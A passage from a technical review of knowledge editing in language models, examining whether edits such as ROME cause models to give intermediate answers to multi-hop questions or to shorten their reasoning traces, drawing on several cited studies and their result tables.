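An edit might still create a sink in the narrower sense. ROME's search favours vectors that make later heads attend to the subject, and adding a component in the first token's direction could achieve this. This is an inference, and the subject's vector may resemble the first token's only partly, because each layer normalises the vector before computing keys and values. A very large component in the sink's direction would therefore shrink everything else, including the content that makes "New York" more probable. A smaller component could attract attention without shrinking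 that content too much.

One could test this by comparing the edited subject's vector with the first token's at every layer, before and after the edit. If the similarity rose towards 0.95 and the value vectors became shorter, that would support the claim that the edit had created a sink. If the similarity stayed low while attention rose, the edit must attract attention in another way. Until someone makes these measurements, the good performance of models with strong first-token sinks is not evidence that over-attention to an edited entity is harmless.

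## Whether edits make a model stop reasoning early

Suppose an edit makes a model name Steve Jobs instead of Bill Gates as the founder of Microsoft. When asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the edited model answers "Steve Jobs". The correct answer would now be Reed College, where Jobs studied, but the model answers as if it had recalled the new fact and then stopped one hop short.

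Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* to illustrate editing overfit, their term for an edited model's tendency to give the inserted answer to questions that involve the edited subject or relation but have a different answer. Over-attention to "Microsoft" could produce such an error, but in this example the model writes no reasoning trace that the edit could have shortened.

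### How strongly edits favour the intermediate answer

Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J and measured the average probability of three answers to multi-hop questions. In the Microsoft example, these are the inserted answer (Steve Jobs), the answer that was correct before the edit (Harvard) and the answer that is correct after it (Reed College). The table gives the probabilities in percent, and its last column gives the percentage of questions on which the correct answer is more probable than the inserted one.

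| Editing method | Inserted answer | Old answer | Correct answer | Correct beats inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 12.61 | 5.20 | 94.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 42.51 | 8.35 | 8.91 | 25.6 |
| ROME | 41.03 | 3.65 | 17.96 | 34.9 |
| ROME with LTI | 11.12 | 6.43 | 17.17 | 69.8 |
| MEMIT | 25.80 | 5.82 | 18.49 | 50.5 |
| MEMIT with LTI | 16.35 | 7.17 | 17.01 | 61.4 |

ROME raises the inserted answer's average probability from 0.27% to 41.03%, and the correct answer's from 5.20% to 17.96%. The edited model is therefore better than the unedited one at reaching answers that depend on the new fact, but it usually gives the inserted answer a higher probability.

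Zhang and colleagues' remedy, LTI (Learn the Inference), adds two penalties while ROME searches for the new value. Both compare the edited model with the unedited model when the latter is given a prompt that begins with the new fact. One penalises differences in the subject's vector at a later layer, and the other differences in the predicted next token.

With LTI, the inserted answer's probability falls by 30 percentage points, but the correct answer's probability doesn't rise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reducing overfit can improve performance on complex tasks, and LTI does double how often the correct answer is more probable than the inserted one. But on multi-hop questions, this happens only because the inserted answer becomes less probable. If the edited model had been stopping one hop short and LTI had made it continue, the correct answer should have become more probable.

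The penalty on the predicted token seems to matter more. Removing it brought the results close to those of ordinary ROME, while removing the penalty on the subject's vector preserved part of the improvement. A plausible reason is that the penalty on the predicted token keeps the search from making the new answer much more probable than the unedited model would make it after reading the fact.

Overfit got worse when Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases of the new fact to MEMIT's training text, but it decreased on every test when they added other facts about the subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters. This fits the earlier observation that almost nothing in ROME's loss discourages the new answer where it would be wrong.

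### Whether the model works out the second hop

A model that gives an intermediate answer may have failed to find the final answer, or may have found it but ranked it lower. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested which was the case in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* by removing the intermediate answer from GPT-J's possible outputs and checking whether the correct answer then ranked first.

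They took two-hop questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark for edited models, and used ROME to edit the fact needed for the first hop. Eight examples of short answers preceded each question, so that the model would answer without writing out any steps. They define the overfit rate as

overfit rate = (correct after removal − correct before removal) / correct after removal

| Edited layers | Correct before removal | Correct after removal | Overfit rate |
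|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 125 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 85 | 121 | 29.8% |
| 10 | 69 | 113 | 38.9% |
| 15 | 61 | 84 | 27.4% |
| 20 | 28 | 30 | 6.7% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23 | 52 | 55.8% |

With layer 5 edited, the model gave the intermediate answer in 36 cases where it had also found the correct one. The model didn't stop after the first hop in these cases, but the edited fact outscored the final answer. Removing the intermediate answer raised the number of correct answers to 121, almost as many as in the unedited model.

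The counts don't match the accuracies that He and colleagues report for the same edits. At layer 5, for example, 28.3% accuracy on 240 questions would mean 68 correct answers, but the count is 85. The two analyses may use different questions or scoring rules, so the overfit rates are only a rough guide.

The rate is low for layer 20 because the model often has no new fact to overfit to after a late edit, not because the edit is better. When He and colleagues rephrased the question about the edited fact, the model answered correctly in 92.5% of cases after an edit to layer 5 but in only 31.7% after an edit to layer 20. One likely reason is that rephrasing changes the subject's key more in later layers. The average cosine similarity between the keys in the original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

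Late edits can also fail because too few layers remain for the second hop, which He et al. call hopping too late. Edits to the first fact gave 28.3% correct two-hop answers in layer 5 and 3.3% in layer 20. Edits to the second fact worked better in the later layer, with 3.9% correct in layer 5 and 10.0% in layer 20. Of the failures in these experiments, hopping too late is the closest to reasoning that ends too soon, but the network's fixed depth cuts the computation short, rather than a decision to stop.

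The proposed remedy is redundant editing, which writes the same fact into several layers so that a copy is available wherever a question needs it. With six edited layers, average accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. This average hides opposite results for the two kinds of edit:

| Measure | Layer 5 | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop accuracy, first fact edited | 28.3 | 23.3 |
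| Two-hop accuracy, second fact edited | 3.9 | 39.8 |
| Accuracy on the unedited first fact, second fact edited | 74.9 | 50.1 |
| Neighbour score on CounterFact | 76.3 | 17.0 |

The whole gain comes from questions where the edited fact is the second hop. The correct answer there is the inserted answer, so a model that gives this answer too readily will score well. The fall in the neighbour score suggests that part of the gain comes from this tendency. For questions like the Microsoft one, where the edited fact is the first hop, redundant editing lowered accuracy and raised the overfit rate.

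It also made the model's text much more repetitive. The fluency score from He and colleagues, which is lower when the same phrases recur, fell from 620.9 to 289.8. This much repetition would be more likely to lengthen a reasoning model's trace than to shorten it.

### Whether over-attention produces the intermediate answer

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor He and colleagues report attention weights. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked at individual attention heads in GPT-2 models and TinyLLaMA. They removed connections between components one at a time and kept those the model needs to recall a fact. They used the logit lens to see which tokens each remaining component favours.

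In one case, an edit changed the home country of the fashion designer Thierry Mugler from France to China. When asked for the official currency or the capital of his home country, the edited model answered "China". Before the edit, one attention head had extracted the answer to the second hop and copied it to the end of the prompt. After the edit, the same head extracted "China".

This places the error in an attention head, but it doesn't show that the head attended more to Mugler's name. In one of Yao and colleagues' one-hop examples, a head attended to the word "controller" and also output it. After a ROME edit that made "Intel" the new answer, the head output "Intel" instead. Since the head had attended to "controller" all along, new content alone could explain the change.

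The unedited model may not have taken two hops. When Yao and colleagues removed the words for the first hop from a prompt, the model still gave the second-hop answer. It may have associated Mugler directly with the euro, without using France as an intermediate step. If so, an edit could replace one direct association with another without breaking a chain of reasoning. Yao and colleagues describe cases but give no rate, so it is unknown how common this pattern is.

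Wang and colleagues' results on one-hop prompts suggest that over-attention probably plays a role. When a prompt asked about another property of the edited subject, restoring the original attention weights made the inserted answer much less probable. The Microsoft question also names the edited subject but asks for something else.

The Microsoft question depends on the edited founder, whereas the question about the Eiffel Tower's colour doesn't depend on the edited location. This makes the effect of restoring the original attention hard to predict. Restoring it for "Microsoft" might make "Steve Jobs" less probable as an answer, but might also weaken the information the model could use to get to Reed College. It is plausible that over-attention leads models to give intermediate answers to two-hop questions, but this hasn't been tested.

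### Facts stored in a form that the second hop cannot use

Many researchers attribute two-hop failures to the model having learned the new fact but not how to reason with it. CaKE, an editing method based on this idea, trains the model on practice questions that another language model writes for each edit. Shi (2026) argues instead, in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, that the second hop is intact and that fine-tuning stores the new fact in the wrong form.

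Most of Shi's experiments use fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. The questions have two hops, and only the first is edited. Shi calls the entity that connects the hops the bridge, such as the country in "the capital of the country where gelato originated".

After an edit that moves gelato's origin to Portugal, the fine-tuned model answers "Rome", which takes both hops but starts from the old country. After another edit makes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the model is asked for the official language of her country and answers "Latvia", the bridge entity. Answers that name the bridge entity make up 25% to 56% of the errors after fine-tuning or CaKE, depending on the model and training method. The rest are other kinds of error, such as answers based on the old fact.

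Shi tested at which layers the second hop needs the bridge. The prompt for the second hop contained a description of the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. At the description's last token, Shi replaced the vector with the one that the unedited model computes for the country's name in the neutral sentence "This is about [country]". In Qwen2.5 7B, replacing the vector in one of layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the prompt named the country. Replacing it in late layers had little effect.

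Shi also blocked attention to the bridge. Blocking it from the early layers onwards removed 40% to 48% of correct answers in the three models tested. In Qwen2.5, blocking it only from layer 24 of 28 onwards kept 99% of the correct answers, so attention to the bridge matters mainly before the last few layers. Since more than half of the correct answers remained after the early block, the models must often reach the answer by another route, perhaps directly from the subject.

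Before any edit, Qwen2.5's vector at the bridge was closer to the new country's vector than to the old one's in 23% of questions. Fine-tuning raised this share only to 38%, although the edited model recalled the new fact almost perfectly when asked directly. When Shi replaced the vector at the bridge with the new country's vector, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on how the model had learned the fact. Inserting the vector of the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. Most of the damage therefore lies at the bridge, not in the model's ability to take the second hop.

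**Training the bridge directly.** Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the fine-tuning loss:

new loss = old loss + 3 × (‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖² + change at other subjects)

Here h is the edited model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and e is the unedited model's vector for "Latvia" in the neutral sentence. The last term keeps the vectors for other people's countries from changing. The table shows accuracy in percent on 213 questions.

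| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

CaKE's practice questions hardly help here, which is evidence against the models lacking reasoning skills. The absolute figures depend on lenient scoring, which counts a question as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in the first ten tokens of output for either of two phrasings. Under a stricter rule that also rejects any output that contains the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 50% in Qwen2.5 and the unedited model scored 35%.

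AlphaEdit's result is the most relevant to over-attention because AlphaEdit, like ROME, edits MLP layers at the subject's position. Its accuracy was close to that of the unedited model with its original facts, so an edit at that position doesn't have to disrupt the second hop. When only the second-hop fact was edited, AlphaEdit got just 6% to 12% of answers correct, because the question never names the edited subject.

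Shi's account can explain intermediate answers without appealing to over-attention. If the second hop has no usable entity at the bridge, the strongest remaining candidate may be the word that fine-tuning trained the model to produce. But Shi did not compare attention weights before and after the edits. Replacing the vector at the bridge could also change where later heads attend, which may explain part of the repair.

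### What edited reasoning models write

All of this evidence comes from models answering directly, but one of Shi's experiments gives a hint about written reasoning. The unedited Qwen2.5 often wrote out its reasoning before answering, whereas the trained versions answered briefly. To compare them fairly, Shi put four examples of direct answers before every question.

In Shi's study, training on new facts does seem to have shortened what the model writes. The likely cause is that the model trained on short statements for 40 rounds, not that it attended to an entity. Shi mentions the shorter output only in passing and gives no figures for length.

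In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited a reasoning model, the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 Llama. They let it generate text freely and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the results, in percent, of single edits on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. SCR is a method that leaves the weights unchanged and instead retrieves the new fact and adds it to the prompt.

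| Method | Edited question | Rephrased question | Questions that build on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 84.0 | 41.9 |

ROME almost always succeeds on CounterFact prompts that need only a short completion, but here it failed on most edited questions. According to Ren and colleagues, the edit can produce the right next token, but the reasoning that follows often returns to outdated knowledge. The model may also make up a plausible explanation that keeps its reasoning coherent, or ignore the original question. They give no rates for these behaviours.

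When a trace returns to the old fact, the model has kept reasoning after producing the new answer, so it has not stopped early. Free reasoning may even make this return more likely. Xie and colleagues found that text mentioning the old answer can bring it back after an edit, and a trace that mentions Bill Gates would do the same job as that text. A model that ignores the question fits over-attention better, but Ren and colleagues' main results don't include attention weights.

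They also tested mathematical reasoning. After 10 successive ROME edits, average accuracy had fallen by 2.74 points, and after 100 it was close to zero. AlphaEdit left accuracy almost unchanged even after 100 edits. Accuracy can't show whether the damaged models stopped too soon or never finished. Nguyen and colleagues' pruned models, for example, often failed because they repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

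The most drastic change in written reasoning appears in a study of models that process images and text. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Vision-R1, which normally writes its reasoning between two markers and then gives a marked answer. They measured the percentage of outputs that still had this format and the percentage that were garbled or repetitive.

| Method | How it stores the edit | Valid format | Garbled or repetitive |
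|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Changes the weights | 0 | 27.5 |
| LoRA | Adds trained matrices | 0 | 18.5 |
| WISE | Trains a side memory | 0 | 68.0 |
| GRACE | Looks up edits in a codebook | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| LiveEdit | Adds small expert modules | 53.9 | 1.5 |
| IKE | Puts the fact in the prompt | 85.5 | 0 |

After fine-tuning, no output had a valid format, yet more than 70% were neither garbled nor repetitive. These may have been bare answers, which would mean the edit removed the reasoning trace, or the model may have reasoned without the markers. The format score can't distinguish between the two. The comparison also lacks the unedited Vision-R1. IKE doesn't change the weights and still scored only 85.5% on format, so some of the format failures may have other causes.

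Huang and colleagues think the edits produce activations that later layers never received in training. The edits may also train the model to give the new answer without a reasoning trace first. Training can make a model skip its reasoning on a cue, as hybrid models do in their no-trace mode. Neither explanation depends on the model over-attending to an entity, and Huang and colleagues did not test ROME, the method with the strongest evidence of over-attention.

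They also describe traces in which the model argues against the new fact. In one example, an edit labels a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model identifies the building in its trace, notes the contradiction and rejects the edit. Such traces are easiest to observe with IKE, because IKE preserves the reasoning format. With IKE, 57.2% of answers for ordinary images both matched the new fact and relied on it, compared with 10.8% for images that contradicted the fact. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, so these cases show how a reasoning model handles a contradiction, not how a change to its weights affects it.

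Both studies measured answers, format and use of the new fact. Neither study's main results include the length of the reasoning traces or where the model ended them.

### How often unedited models skip a hop

Reasoning models skip steps even without edits, so attributing missing steps to an edit requires a baseline. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) examined 1,080 responses from six unedited reasoning models, including the distilled Llama model that Ren and colleagues edited. The models answered questions from supporting documents in the prompt. Each new document a model drew on counted as a hop, and annotators compared the number of hops with the number the question required.

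On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the easiest of the three question sets, most models took exactly the required hops, all correct, in about 80% of responses, so they skipped a hop in at most about 20%. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the larger models took exactly the right hops in 45% to 65% of responses, so they skipped a hop in at most 35% to 55%. The true rates must be lower, because these limits include every kind of error and the most common error on all three sets was taking extra hops.

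Reasoning models tend to take too many steps rather than too few, so an edit would have to overcome this tendency to make a model stop reasoning too early.

Yadav and colleagues report that correct answers come almost only from traces with exactly the right hops. But on MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 answered very accurately even though far fewer of its traces met this standard. The model may have taken some hops without writing them down, so a shorter trace after an edit does not necessarily mean that the model stopped reasoning early.

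Yadav and colleagues' rates can't be used directly as a baseline for edited models, because their questions come with documents, whereas an edit changes a fact stored in the weights. The same model's traces on the same questions before the edit would be a closer baseline.

### Whether an intermediate answer would shorten a trace

None of the experiments described here measures both attention to an edited entity and the length of the reasoning trace. The last step of the explanation, that an intermediate answer leads to a shorter trace, is therefore supported only by argument.

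An edit could shorten a trace if the inserted answer came to dominate the model's conclusions. Traces normally end after a statement like "so the answer is Steve Jobs", so once the model has written one, the end-of-thinking token may become the most probable continuation. ThinkEdit alters the length of traces with a small change to the weights, but unlike a factual edit, it targets a direction associated with length.

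A stronger reason to expect the trace to continue is that "Steve Jobs" is the correct first step in a trace, although it is an error as a direct answer. Once the model has written the name, later positions can attend to it instead of "Microsoft". The second hop then becomes an ordinary question about Steve Jobs, and the edit has not changed the model's information about him.

Writing out the steps would also avoid two of the problems behind the failed direct answers. The second hop could use all the network's layers, so it could not come too late, and it would start from a written name instead of a poorly stored bridge. He et al. and Shi deliberately tested their models without written steps, so their error rates may not apply to models that write out their reasoning.
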